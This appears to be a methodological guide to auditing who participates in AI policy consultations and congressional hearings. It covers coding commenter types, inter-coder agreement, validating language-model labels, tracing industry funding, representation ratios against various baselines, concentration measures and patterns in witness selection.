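Fan and Yao had only the titles of the EPA comments to identify who sent them. Their main rule labelled a comment "individual" if its title contained "submitted by", "on behalf of" or "written by", and "organisation" otherwise. Under this rule, 28.6 per cent of the comments were organisational. The share was 14.4 per cent under a stricter rule that also looked for anonymous comments and added an "other" category.

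The main rule would mislabel two invented titles, treating "Comment submitted by Ohio Cement Council" as an individual's comment and "Anonymous public comment" as an organisation's. Fan and Yao point out that "on behalf of" is also ambiguous, since it could introduce a sick relative or a corporation.

The choice of rule can reverse a conclusion. If organisations make up 20 per cent of the baseline, their representation ratio is 1.43 under the main rule and 0.72 under the stricter one, so they appear over-represented under the first and under-represented under the second.

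The effect is larger when researchers measure which side had a majority. In Fan and Yao's study, organisations made up most of the commenters on 71 of 116 heavily discussed provisions under the main rule, but on only 4 of 111 under the stricter one. Fan and Yao say their finding about organisations depends on the main rule, and they plan a blind check of 200 to 300 labels. Until someone does that check, nobody knows which rule gives the more accurate percentage. An auditor with a similar problem should do such a check first.

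### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

To test a codebook, two people code the same sample of names without seeing each other's answers. They will agree on some names by luck, especially if one type is very common. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders sort 100 commenters into three types.

| | Coder B: industry | Coder B: civil society | Coder B: individual | Total for A |
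|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: industry** | 34 | 5 | 1 | 40 |
| **Coder A: civil society** | 7 | 21 | 2 | 30 |
| **Coder A: individual** | 1 | 2 | 27 | 30 |
| **Total for B** | 42 | 28 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 34 + 21 + 27 = 82 names, so observed agreement is 0.82.

Chance agreement is the share of names on which the coders would agree if each assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as before. Coder A chooses industry 40 per cent of the time and coder B 42 per cent, so both would choose it for 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168 of the names. The figures for civil society and individuals are 0.30 × 0.28 = 0.084 and 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.090. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.342. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.342) / (1 − 0.342), or 0.73.

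Researchers often ask for at least 0.70, the threshold that Fan and Yao set in advance for one of their coding tasks. On a widely used scale by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and anything higher is "almost perfect". These cut-offs are conventions, and a sample of 100 is too small to apply them strictly, since the true value here could lie between about 0.61 and 0.84.

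It also helps to calculate kappa for each type, treating the others as a single category. In the example it is 0.86 for individuals, 0.71 for industry and 0.61 for civil society. Of the 18 disagreements, 12 are between industry and civil society, so the auditor should improve how the codebook separates those two types, perhaps with a clearer rule for industry-funded charities.

Raw agreement is especially misleading when nearly all commenters are individuals. Suppose two coders each label 10 of 100 commenters as organisations, but agree on only four of those. They still agree on 88 of the 100, because they both label 84 others as individuals. Kappa is only 0.33, and the auditor would have little idea which commenters are organisations.

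### Checking a language model's labels

A language model can label thousands of names quickly, and the auditor can check its labels against human ones. Two people code a sample of names without seeing the model's labels, settle their disagreements, and compare the result with the model's labels. The sample should exclude names that the auditor used to improve the prompt, because the model will score better on those.

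A simple random sample may contain none of the groups that matter most. In Spangher and colleagues' data, individuals sent about 7.7 million comments, industry 164,000, and labour unions about 5,500. Only about one in 30 random samples of 50 comments would include one from a union. Drawing perhaps 50 names from each type the model assigned solves this.

The check must also cover the right variable. Tran and colleagues report a kappa of 1.00, but it measures agreement among four people labelling passages that contain citations. The relevant figure for the commenter types is the 84 per cent. Good performance on easy distinctions also doesn't guarantee good performance on hard ones. When Fan and Yao tested software that sorted changes in rules, its kappa against human readers on the most difficult distinction was 0.14, compared with 0.82 between two humans.

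Models can sort organisations well. *Measuring Social Integration Through Participation* (2026) tested models on Finnish interviews with displaced Karelians, where they assigned organisations and leisure activities to expert-designed categories and scored about 94 per cent as high as humans. But their errors were rarely random, which is a problem for an audit. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), random errors mostly blur the differences between groups, while systematic errors push estimates in one direction. A model that keeps filing trade associations under "civil society" would make industry look smaller than it is.

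The human sample can correct the model's total. Suppose a model labels 400 of 1,000 commenters as industry. People check 100 of these and 100 of the other 600, and find that 90 of the first group and 15 of the second are industry. The corrected total is 400 × 0.90 + 600 × 0.15 = 450, which raises industry's share from 40 to 45 per cent.

Even after a total is corrected, later calculations that use the model's labels can be wrong. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) explains that even mostly accurate labels can bias a regression, which estimates how one variable changes with others, if the labeling errors are related to the variables in it. Suppose the 90 industry commenters the model missed are mostly trade associations, and agencies grant associations' requests more often than companies'. A study using the model's labels would then underestimate industry's success. Statistical packages such as *dsl*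 use the human-coded sample to adjust for this.

The wording of the prompt is another source of error. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) cites a replication of 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies, in which a few rewordings of the prompt could make any result statistically significant. The auditor should choose the prompt before looking at results, publish it, and report how much industry's share changes under two or three other wordings.

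When a person and a model disagree on a label, the person may be wrong, or the codebook may allow both answers, as *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) points out. *Codebook LLMs* (2024), a study of models applying political scientists' codebooks, has a category for errors in the original human labels. It makes sense to reread the disagreements and correct any wrong human labels, but also to publish the kappa from before the corrections.

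### Names that fit two types

Ban and colleagues group trade associations with business, while Tran and colleagues keep them separate and find that they cite more legal and government sources than companies do. An auditor who records the two separately can still add them to get industry's total share. That total may count the same interest twice, because a company can send its own letter and also pay for its association's.

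**Law firms.** Spangher and colleagues' software labelled about 4,000 comments as coming from law firms. But when they measured which interests language models favored, they counted each commenter as the interest it filed for. That is the better choice for this audit, since a law firm writing for a hospital chain represents the chain's interests. If the comment doesn't name the client, federal lobbying disclosures sometimes do. If neither does, the auditor can record "law firm, client unknown" and should not add the comment to any other type.

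**Former officials.** A former deputy secretary of commerce who now advises an AI company usually speaks for the company. Matching software can easily misclassify such a witness as a government official, because "Department of Commerce" in the witness's title matches a federal agency on the reference list. The simplest rule is to code the present employer and record the former post, with its dates, in another column. The curriculum vitae that non-governmental witnesses attach to their House testimony usually lists both.

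A film studio that wants payment for training data and an AI developer that wants it free are both businesses, so a count that gives "business" half the witnesses at a copyright hearing would conceal the main dispute. AI companies also disagree with each other. *The AI influence network's power players* (Axios, 2026) reports that Meta put $45 million into a political group that fights state AI bills, while *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) traces groups that warn about AI's harms to allies of Meta's rival Anthropic.

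An audit of AI policy needs to divide business into subtypes. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) offers a scheme that groups 34 specific roles, such as chipmakers and frontier AI labs, into 12 broader categories, such as compute supply and model developers. The auditor can assign each witness or commenter a specific role and report the broader category wherever a role has only two or three members.

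### Tracing who pays

Coding witnesses by employer overlooks who funds think tanks and academics. The Progressive Policy Institute, for example, would be coded as a think tank. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*, a 2021 database, lists the institute among 58 groups that received money from Google, Facebook and Amazon, though not necessarily in the same year, and says it testified in defence of big technology companies. Chalfant (2026), in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, reported that the institute also won an OpenAI grant in August 2026. The grants, to 14 projects, totalled $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models.

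The same grants show why funding is weak evidence of what a group will argue. They went to organisations across the political spectrum, and one will pay for a joint project on AI and jobs by the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the liberal Urban Institute. The think tanks may also have held their views long before they received the money, and the funder may have chosen them for those views.

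The Tech Transparency Project built its database from the three companies' disclosures between 2015 and 2021, and found at least 771 funded groups in the United States. Company lists are a good place to start, but they omit whatever the companies chose not to disclose and may include groups that are no longer funded. The Future of Music Coalition, for example, said Google kept listing it after the funding ended in 2016. The database also predates the recent growth of AI companies, so an auditor would have to add firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

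The Good Lobby's *What if US interest drives Brussels most influential think tanks* summarises an investigation by the news organisation Follow the Money, which put the think tanks' funding at about €350 million, at least €115 million of it from American sources. Google, Microsoft and Meta were among the donors.

For academics, the best source is often the acknowledgements in their papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) uses them because they identify direct funding with few false matches. But acknowledgements won't reveal a second job. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five of a prominent policy paper's 17 authors had for-profit industry affiliations that the paper did not disclose. The five included a vice-president of AI research at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies. An auditor should therefore search for company roles as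 well as grants.

Some money is impossible to trace. The Quincy Institute notes that even fairly open think tanks may accept anonymous gifts or report donations in very broad ranges. Both sides of the AI debate have such gaps. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises safety campaigners for routing money through a non-profit that hides its donors. Their main opponent, Leading the Future, names all its own donors but funds a non-profit that probably has undisclosed ones.

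The auditor also has to decide how distant a tie can be and still count. A grant from an AI company clearly counts, but a grant from a foundation whose donor invested in one is harder to judge. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, questioned the independence of a UN panel because it had links to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. If the auditor counted every such link as an industry tie, much of the AI safety field might be classified as industry, including groups that campaign for stricter rules.

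One solution is to record direct company funding and indirect ties in separate columns, with the year and, where possible, the share of the organisation's budget. One label per organisation isn't enough. For example, the AI research institute Epoch AI lists philanthropic gifts on its *Support us* page alongside work for both Google DeepMind and the EU AI Office, which helps to enforce the AI Act. The page may omit engagements worth less than $30,000.

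### Keeping the position separate

A third option is to code what participants argue for. Suppose 20 witnesses testify on a bill to license AI developers. Six work for AI companies or their associations, four work at universities or think tanks that take money from such companies, and ten have neither tie. Four of the six industry witnesses, two of the four from funded institutions and one of the other ten oppose the bill.

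| Way of coding | Witnesses counted | Share of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Employer is industry | 6 | 30% |
| Employer or funder is industry | 10 | 50% |
| Witness opposes the bill | 7 | 35% |

Reports could accurately put industry's share of the seats at this hearing at either 30 or 50 per cent, depending on whether they sort witnesses by employer or by funder. It is usually best to give the employer figure first, because other researchers can reproduce it from the witness list. The funder figure belongs beside it, as a range if some funding is unknown.

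A witness's position on the bill should never determine their stakeholder type. If the auditor files the seven opponents under "industry" because of their position, the data will show that industry unanimously opposes licensing, although two of the six company witnesses supported the bill.

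## Measuring over- and under-representation against a baseline

After classifying every participant by type, an auditor can calculate each group's share of the total. That share alone doesn't show whether the group is over-represented. It also depends on whom the auditor includes in the total, which made a large difference in two consultations on AI.

### The US and Australian counts

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) sorts the responses to AI consultations in three countries. In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the president, consulted for about five weeks in early 2024 on AI models with open weights. Anyone who downloads the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, can run and alter the model. Australia's industry department consulted for two months in mid-2023 on how to support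 responsible AI.

| Type | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 161 |
| Firms | 30 | 106 |
| Think tanks, universities and research institutes | 25 | 66 |
| Non-profits | 17 | 65 |
| Trade associations | 9 | 30 |
| Government | 0 | 5 |
| Other | 4 | 14 |
| **Total** | **326** | **447** |

Firms and trade associations sent similar shares of the comments from organisations in the two countries, 39 of 85 (46 per cent) in the United States and 136 of 286 (48 per cent) in Australia. Three more letters from American firms would have closed the gap. Industry's share of all comments was two and a half times as high in Australia (136 of 447, or 30 per cent) as in the United States (39 of 326, or 12 per cent), because individuals sent 74 per cent of the US comments and only 36 per cent of the Australian ones.

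The first pair of figures describes all the letters that officials received, and the second describes the balance among organised interests. Organisations of every kind took part in greater numbers in Australia than in the US, although Australia has about a twelfth of the population, and more individuals wrote per capita too. An auditor who published only the first pair would give the false impression that Australian companies had crowded out other organisations more than American ones had.

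The Colombian responses don't fit this comparison because the form asked respondents which sector they worked in. Only one of the 73 counts as an individual, while 42 count as academia. A lecturer who wrote to the NTIA in a personal capacity would probably count as an individual.

Recomputing shares from the counts can catch reporting errors. The paper's text gives Australian trade associations 14.3 per cent of submissions, while its table gives them 6.7 per cent. The counts support the table, since 30 of 447 is 6.7 per cent. The table lists 14.3 per cent as the share of non-profits, so the figure in the text may come from the wrong line. Adding up the Australian percentages in the text, which total about 106, is a quick way to notice the problem. Relying on the text would put industry's share of all submissions at 38 per cent instead of 30.

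The Australian record is also incomplete, so the 48 per cent describes only the published submissions. The department received 510 submissions and published 447. Industry's share of the organisations would be 57 per cent if it sent all 63 unpublished submissions, and 39 per cent if other organisations sent them all. Another 549 participants attended roundtables or an online town hall, and the government released no details of who they were.

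### The representation ratio

To judge whether 46 or 48 per cent is high, the auditor divides it by industry's share of a baseline:

representation ratio = (group's participants ÷ all participants) ÷ (group's size in the baseline ÷ size of the whole baseline)

The Sunlight Foundation's *Just how unequal is political voice in Washington?* (2012) reports the political scientist Kay Schlozman's figures on organisations active in Washington. In her figures, executives are perhaps 10 per cent of US adults, but about 74 per cent of the organisations represent their interests, so their share of organisations is 7.4 times their share of adults. Professionals are another 10 per cent of adults and have 17.3 per cent of the organisations, a ratio of 1.7. The remaining 80 per cent of adults have less than 10 per cent of the organisations, a ratio of about 0.1.

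The ratio's maximum depends on the group's share of the baseline. A group that makes up half the baseline can't score above 2, even if it sends every comment, while a group that makes up 1 per cent could reach 100. Small groups can also have erratic ratios, because one more letter may double their share of comments. For both reasons, the auditor should print the group's shares of the comments and the baseline next to the ratio.

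The ratio also equals a group's participation rate divided by the rate for the whole baseline. Suppose a rule on medical AI affects 100 developers and 900 hospitals, and 12 developers and 30 hospitals comment. The developers' rate is 12 per cent and the overall rate is 42 in 1,000, or 4.2 per cent, so the developers' ratio is 2.9. The hospitals' rate is 3.3 per cent, which gives a ratio of 0.8. The developers' rate and ratio are both 3.6 times the hospitals'.

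So an auditor who only wants to compare two groups doesn't need a complete baseline. If the rule also affects millions of patients whom nobody can count, adding them would change both ratios, but the developers would still be 3.6 times as well represented as the hospitals.

### Candidate baselines

If public consultation should treat citizens as equals, the adult population is the natural baseline. But it is hard to decide whom an organisation represents. *Organizations and the Democratic Representation of Interests* (2015) found that by 2011 barely a quarter of the organisations active in Washington were membership associations. Most of the others, such as corporations, universities and hospitals, have no members in the ordinary sense. A letter from Microsoft could be counted as representing its shareholders, its staff or the people who use its software, and each choice produces a different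 ratio. Schlozman's figure of 7.4 depends on counting companies as representatives of executives.

The adult population is also a poor baseline when a rule falls heavily on a few people. Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully used automation to identify and reclaim supposed welfare overpayments. A Royal Commission reported on it while the AI consultation was open, and Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have made people more willing to respond. Suppose a government proposes a rule for such systems, and welfare recipients are 20 per cent of adults but 90 per cent of the people whose records the systems check. If recipients and their organisations send 9 per cent of the comments, their ratio is 0.45 against the adult population and 0.1 against the people affected.

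A baseline of affected people fits the idea that those who bear a rule's consequences should have a say in it, but a headcount doesn't measure how much each of them has at stake. A company that must rebuild its only product counts the same as a job applicant who will receive an extra notice. The auditor can report companies and members of the public separately, each against its own baseline, since any single weighting of the two groups would be arbitrary.

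The auditor needs to list the affected groups before opening the docket, or groups that submitted nothing will not appear in the results. Among nearly 12,000 organisations, Schlozman found none that represented Walmart's shop workers, people awaiting trial on a felony charge, or recipients of means-tested benefits. Some of these groups have a strong interest in AI rules, because governments and employers may use software to make decisions about them.

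For organisations, the equivalent baseline is every organisation that might reasonably have commented. Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues built one for the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, in *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (2024). They collected 264,709 comments on 239 dockets and matched the commenters to databases of nearly 500,000 banks, credit unions, listed companies and non-profits. Twelve per cent of commercial banks had commented on at least one rule, compared with 3 per cent of savings associations, 2 per cent of credit unions and 0.2 per cent of other non-profits. Commercial banks were six times as likely as credit unions to have commented.

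Comparing types of organisation can miss differences in wealth within each type, which the databases also recorded. Credit unions that commented had average assets of about $675 million, against $183 million for those that did not. Commenting banks had more than three times the assets of other banks. A docket in which credit unions had a ratio of 1 could still contain comments from only the largest of them. But wealth does not explain the whole gap between types. At about $1 billion in assets, a commercial bank had a 29 per cent chance of commenting, compared with 12 per cent for a non-profit savings association.

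Lists of banks already exist because banks have to report to regulators. An auditor of AI rules will seldom find an equivalent list of AI developers, let alone of the businesses that use their products, and may have to use the organisations already active on the issue as a baseline. This baseline has the advantage of separating the effect of the consultation from the effect of who had organised beforehand. Binderkrantz, Blom-Hansen and Senninger (2019), in *Countering Bias?*, describe a study by Anne Rasmussen and Brendan Carroll of 220 online consultations that the European Commission ran between 2001 and 2010. Business dominated the consultations even more than it dominated the population of EU interest groups, so the consultations added to an existing imbalance.

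If business's share of the consultations had matched its share of the groups, the ratio would have been 1, but that would not have been a sign of balance. If 80 per cent of active groups are businesses, a ratio of 1 means that businesses also make up 80 per cent of the consultation.

A register of lobbyists is the easiest baseline to reproduce, because the names are official and dated. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen searched US lobbying disclosures for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles and systems, or data centres. Its *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* reports that more than 3,500 lobbyists worked on these subjects in 2025 and 200 software and services companies accounted for 30 per cent of them. Its *Generative Influence* adds that 91 of the top 100 lobbying entities were corporations or corporate trade groups. The search is fairly broad, so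 a company lobbying about a data centre's electricity supply would count as an AI lobbyist even with no view on AI regulation. Someone auditing a narrower rule would need to read the disclosures.

The register lists those who pay for lobbying, so it tends to make industry look normal or even under-represented in a docket. The 46 per cent share that firms and trade associations had among organisations in the NTIA consultation gives very different ratios under three of these baselines:

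| Baseline | Business share of the baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, counting executives as business | about 10% | 4.6 |
| Organisations with lobbyists in Washington | 53% | 0.87 |
| Top 100 entities lobbying on AI in 2025 | 91% | 0.50 |

These ratios are rough because the baselines come from different years and the last covers only the biggest lobbying operations. Even so, based on the same 39 letters, industry is heavily over-represented in the first row and under-represented by half in the last. Because someone could choose a baseline to get the answer they want, the audit plan should state which baseline will be used, and why, before anyone counts the comments.

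### Equal weight for each side

An auditor may instead ask whether officials heard the main arguments, regardless of how many people hold each one. In 2001, the European Commission said it was reforming its consultations to reduce the risk of policymakers "just listening to one side of the argument". According to Binderkrantz and colleagues, it normally picks speakers for its stakeholder conferences so that opposing interests are heard. *Who feeds information to regulators*, a study of consultations by EU agencies, describes a practical need for variety, since officials have to learn about hazards and harms to outsiders as well as what a product's makers know.

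Under this baseline, each side's expected share is one divided by the number of sides. If 40 organisations take a position on a proposal to restrict open weights and 30 oppose it, the opponents' share is 75% against an expected 50%, a ratio of 1.5. The calculation needs the separate column for position because firms of the same type can disagree.

The ratios also depend on how many sides the auditor counts. If ten of the 30 opponents would accept a restriction on only the most powerful models, the auditor could treat them as a third side. Each side's expected share then falls from a half to a third. The remaining 20 opponents, who are half the organisations, still have a ratio of 1.5, but the ten supporters' ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the same as that of the ten in the middle.

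Equal weight for each side is a better baseline for an invited hearing than for an open docket, because a committee with six seats can give three to each side, while an agency can't control who writes to it. Equal weight can also mislead when nearly all the evidence is on one side, since a balanced panel then makes a settled question look open.

### The argument over neutral baselines

Political scientists have argued about the right comparison for decades. *Interest Groups and Interests*, an encyclopedia entry, explains the pluralist view that people organise almost automatically once something threatens their interests, and that the new groups counteract the existing ones. In 1960 E. E. Schattschneider objected that the chorus in the pluralists' heaven "sings with a strong upper-class accent", meaning that organised groups over-represent the upper class.

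Schlozman, with Sidney Verba, Henry Brady and others, tested this on records of the organisations active in Washington. Schlozman's *Louder Chorus — Same Accent* reports that the number of organisations more than doubled between 1991 and 2011, but the mix of interests hardly changed. Business was a majority in every year studied. Organisations for the less privileged never exceeded 3 per cent, and public interest and identity groups together never reached 10 per cent.

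Lowery and Gray (2004), in *Bias in the heavenly chorus*, argue against inferring bias from such counts. They say a single list of lobbying organisations can't reveal it, because interests can appear before government in different proportions than in society for many reasons. In AI policy, for example, a hospital that is content with the current rules has no reason to write, while a developer facing a new licence does. Five hundred clinics may send one letter through their association, while ten AI companies may each send their own.

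The objection weakens the claim that 74 per cent is wrong because 10 per cent is right. Schlozman's data cover two decades, which answers the complaint about single lists, but business could still hold a steady majority because companies consistently have reason to lobby more often. The field had not settled on a better standard either. Halpin, Hojnacki and colleagues (2015), in *Images of an unbiased interest system*, asked ten scholars of interest groups to describe an unbiased system, on the grounds that people who study bias must have some idea of what its absence would look like, even if they have never written it down.

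One way to avoid defining perfect balance is to measure relative bias. Lowery and Gray did this for the US states in *On the political origins of bias in the heavenly chorus*. They started from a model of how many organisations of each kind a state supports, and used the results to compare how far traditional business interests dominated in different states in 1997. By this measure, a state where business lobbying goes well beyond what the model predicts is more biased than one where it does not.

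An auditor of AI policy can do something similar more simply, by comparing dockets from the same agency or the same consultation before and after a change in procedure. The US and Australian figures already allow a comparison of this kind. Industry made up 46 per cent of the organisations in the US consultation and 48 per cent in the Australian one, which suggests that neither was much more tilted towards industry than the other. Both could still be tilted, because relative measures cannot detect an imbalance that is the same everywhere.

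Some findings avoid this objection because they hold under any baseline that includes the affected group. Suppose a rule governs software that recommends whether to jail people before trial, and nobody who has been through that process or represents those who have sends a comment. Their ratio is zero. Lowery and Gray's point still applies to the explanation, since people may stay silent because they are satisfied, but that would be surprising among defendants.

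For the groups that did take part, it is best to calculate the ratio against two or three baselines and check whether the result holds. If industry's ratios are 4.6, 1.8 and 1.3, it is over-represented against all three. If the ratios fall on both sides of 1, as they do for the NTIA consultation, the audit should report the disagreement and explain what each ratio measures.

### Measuring concentration

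Industry could have a ratio of exactly 1 in a set of dockets while three companies sent nearly all of its letters. Concentration measures detect this. The most common one, the Herfindahl index, comes from economics, where it measures how far a few firms dominate a market. The auditor squares each participant's share of the total and adds up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose five organisations fill 100 witness seats. If each fills 20, the index is 5 × 0.2², or 0.20, the lowest possible value for five participants. If one fills 60 and the others fill ten each, it is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1², or 0.40. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of organisations that would produce the same concentration if they shared the seats equally, which is 2.5 in the uneven case.

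The index can also be calculated across types of submitter. It is 0.56 for the NTIA consultation and 0.23 for the Australian one. The American figure is higher because individuals sent three-quarters of the comments, which is not the kind of concentration people worry about. Among organisations alone, the index is 0.26 in both countries. The index shows that one group is large but not which one, so an auditor should read it alongside each type's share.

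In one docket where everyone sends a single letter, every participant has the same share and there is no concentration to find. The measure becomes useful across many dockets or hearings, where some organisations appear again and again. With hundreds of participants, though, the Herfindahl index becomes very small and hard to interpret, and it is better to use the share held by the most active 5 per cent:

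top 5% share = comments from the most active 5% of participants ÷ all comments

Suppose 200 organisations send 600 comments on 40 AI dockets, and the ten most active send 18 each. Those ten sent 30 per cent of the comments, but would have sent 5 per cent if every organisation had sent the same number. The Herfindahl index for the same data is only about 0.012, which looks negligible until it is compared with the 0.005 that 200 equal participants would produce.

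Both calculations must count subsidiaries as part of their parent company, or a firm that comments through four of its businesses will look like four smaller participants. Trade associations are harder to assign. Adding an association's letters to its biggest member's total would overstate that company's control, but leaving them separate may understate it, so it is best to report the figure both ways.

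Repeat participants also tend to be richer. Carpenter and colleagues ranked the organisations that commented on Dodd-Frank rules by how many rules each had addressed, and compared the top tenth with the rest. Most trade associations in the top tenth had assets of more than $10 million, while those that commented less often typically had under $1 million. Frequent commenters were also richer among banks, credit unions and other non-profits, but the differences were statistically significant only for trade associations and listed companies.

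## Measuring who is invited to testify

Committees choose their witnesses, so a witness list mostly measures whom the majority party wants to hear from, whereas a docket mainly shows who was willing to write. Refusals probably distort the list little because, according to Ban and colleagues, witnesses are often eager to testify and a committee can subpoena those who aren't.

A witness list does not show whom committee members wanted but could not get. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, reported that House Democrats wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, but only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make it happen. An auditor can identify some of these people by collecting the letters in which members request witnesses.

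### Six decades of witness lists

Ban and colleagues' dataset shows whom Congress usually heard from between 1960 and 2018. The shares below are based on the 732,021 witnesses they could classify. The last column compares House hearings on a specific bill with exploratory hearings, in which the committee studied an issue without a bill.

| Type of witness | Share, 1960–2018 | Larger share at |
|---|---|---|
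| Federal bureaucrat | 25.0% | Exploratory hearings |
| Membership association | 9.4% | Hearings on a bill |
| Corporation | 8.9% | Exploratory hearings |
| Think tank or university | 8.5% | Exploratory hearings |
| Trade association | 6.5% | Hearings on a bill |
| Citizen | 2.8% | No clear difference |
| Labour union | 2.3% | Hearings on a bill |

Corporations and trade associations together supplied nearly seven times as many witnesses as unions, but the balance varies widely between committees. Federal officials dominate hearings of the House Armed Services and Foreign Affairs committees, while business has a larger presence at Energy and Commerce. If House leaders sent an AI bill to Energy and Commerce rather than Armed Services, industry's share of the witnesses would probably rise even if no one's views on AI had changed. A committee's hearings on other subjects are therefore a useful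 baseline for its AI hearings.

### When the mix changes

Ban and colleagues think committees invite people with technical knowledge to exploratory hearings because they want to learn about a subject, and invite groups with many members to hearings on a bill because they want to know who supports it and who will be angry. Hearings on a bill also had more witnesses and a wider range of witness types than exploratory hearings.

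An audit that grouped all business witnesses together would miss part of this pattern, because the mix shifts from companies toward their trade associations once there is a bill. An audit that ignored the stage of the process could also reach the wrong conclusion about unions. If a committee held five exploratory hearings on AI and heard no union witness, the stage might be the reason, so the fair comparison would be with other exploratory hearings.

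The auditor has to sort the hearings by hand to make that comparison. Ban and colleagues classify a hearing as oversight or investigation if its description contains any of 15 terms, including "oversight", "impact" and "information". This rule is reasonable for tens of thousands of hearings, but it would probably exclude a 2023 Senate hearing called "Oversight of AI: Legislating on Artificial Intelligence" from the legislative group.

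The mix of witnesses also varies with party control. When the president's party did not control the House, federal officials' share of witnesses at legislative hearings was 2.6 percentage points lower, or 7.5 per cent below their average. The share from think tanks and universities was about two points higher, a rise of a fifth. The fall in officials' share was concentrated in subjects the president had stressed in State of the Union speeches. Under Democratic majorities, House committees also invited more witnesses from unions and fewer from trade associations.

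An auditor can test whether the House pattern holds in the Senate, which Democrats take over in January 2027 under a Republican president. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that Democrats are debating how to regulate AI quickly. If the pattern holds, Senate AI hearings will feature fewer federal officials and more researchers and union leaders than in 2025–26. A new select committee would make this harder to test, because it would have no earlier hearings to compare with.

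Congress's own staff can also affect who testifies. Until 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment advised committees on new technologies and helped them sort through competing experts. Ban and colleagues compared the two committees that had relied on the office most, the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, with the rest of the House. After the new Republican majority in the House abolished the office, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities fell in those two committees by at least 24 per cent relative to the others. Finding and preparing a scientist to testify takes staff time, and the House had cut committee staff in the same year.

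Only two committees were in the affected group, so anything else that changed in them in 1995 could have contributed. But both committees hold AI hearings today, and if those hearings lack independent experts, one reason may be that the committees have too few staff to find them.

### Measuring analytical content

Witness types matter more if they bring different kinds of information. To test whether they do, Ban and colleagues used House transcripts from 1997 to 2016 to calculate the share of each witness's words that came from a list of analytical keywords. The list combined a dictionary's terms for reasoning, words that members often use when seeking information, and similar word stems.

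Federal officials and researchers had the highest proportions of these keywords, and private citizens and religious groups the lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was 1.7 percentage points, or about 32 words in testimony of average length (about 1,923 words).

The measure is easy to apply to any transcript, but it detects a style of speech. A lobbyist could score well with a confident but mistaken forecast of compliance costs. A parent describing what a chatbot told a child would score poorly, even if the committee had no other way of learning about it. An auditor should therefore avoid ranking witnesses by their scores. The measure is more useful for showing what a committee loses when it drops one type of witness.

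### Six Senate hearings on AI

The best study of witnesses at AI hearings so far is small. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) covers 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recordings from the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The table below regroups Leach's list.

| Hearing | Technology industry | Past or additional industry tie | Others |
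|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI | OpenAI, IBM | Gary Marcus (New York University) | – |
| Principles for regulation | Anthropic | Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal) | Stuart Russell (Berkeley) |
| Legislating on AI | Nvidia, Microsoft | – | A law professor |
| Future of journalism | – | – | Three media executives, a journalism professor |
| Election deepfakes | Three AI start-ups | – | New Hampshire's secretary of state |
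| Insiders' perspectives | – | Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell, William Saunders | A Berkeley policy scholar |
| **Total** | **8** | **5** | **8** |

Leach writes that ten of the sixteen participants came from industry, but the list has 21 participants. By the list, industry's share is 38 per cent counting only the first column and 62 per cent counting the second as well. The higher figure is a misleading measure of industry's voice because Saunders had left OpenAI and was there to give an insider's view of the companies. Ban and colleagues' scheme would also count the three media executives as business, bringing its share to 52 per cent, compared with 17 per cent across all hearings since 1960. No union or member of the public testified.

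Leach also read the transcripts for recurring themes, marking passages of one to six lines and grouping them. Senators as well as companies often expressed three ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies building it serve the national interest.

Reading the testimony can reveal what a count of witnesses misses. Russell, whom the table places outside industry, put the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more, a larger claim about its benefits than any Leach quotes from a company. Reading can also show how a claim changes from one speaker to another. At the first hearing, OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke of one day helping to cure cancer but added that current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses without that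 caveat.

It is harder to show that senators got these ideas from industry. Leach pairs an Nvidia executive's remark that the genie is out of the bottle with a similar one by Senator Cory Booker. But Booker made his at the first hearing and the executive spoke at the third, so Booker can't have picked up the idea from that testimony. Leach was also looking for industry-friendly ideas from the start, and the paper reports no second coder. A stronger version would have two people code every passage without knowing who was speaking, then check which side voiced each idea first.

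### The closed AI Insight Forums

Between September and December 2023, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators held nine private meetings on AI, called Insight Forums. They were not committee hearings, so a witness dataset built from committee records would omit them. Miller (2023) compiled the guest lists in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, published by the non-profit publication Tech Policy Press.

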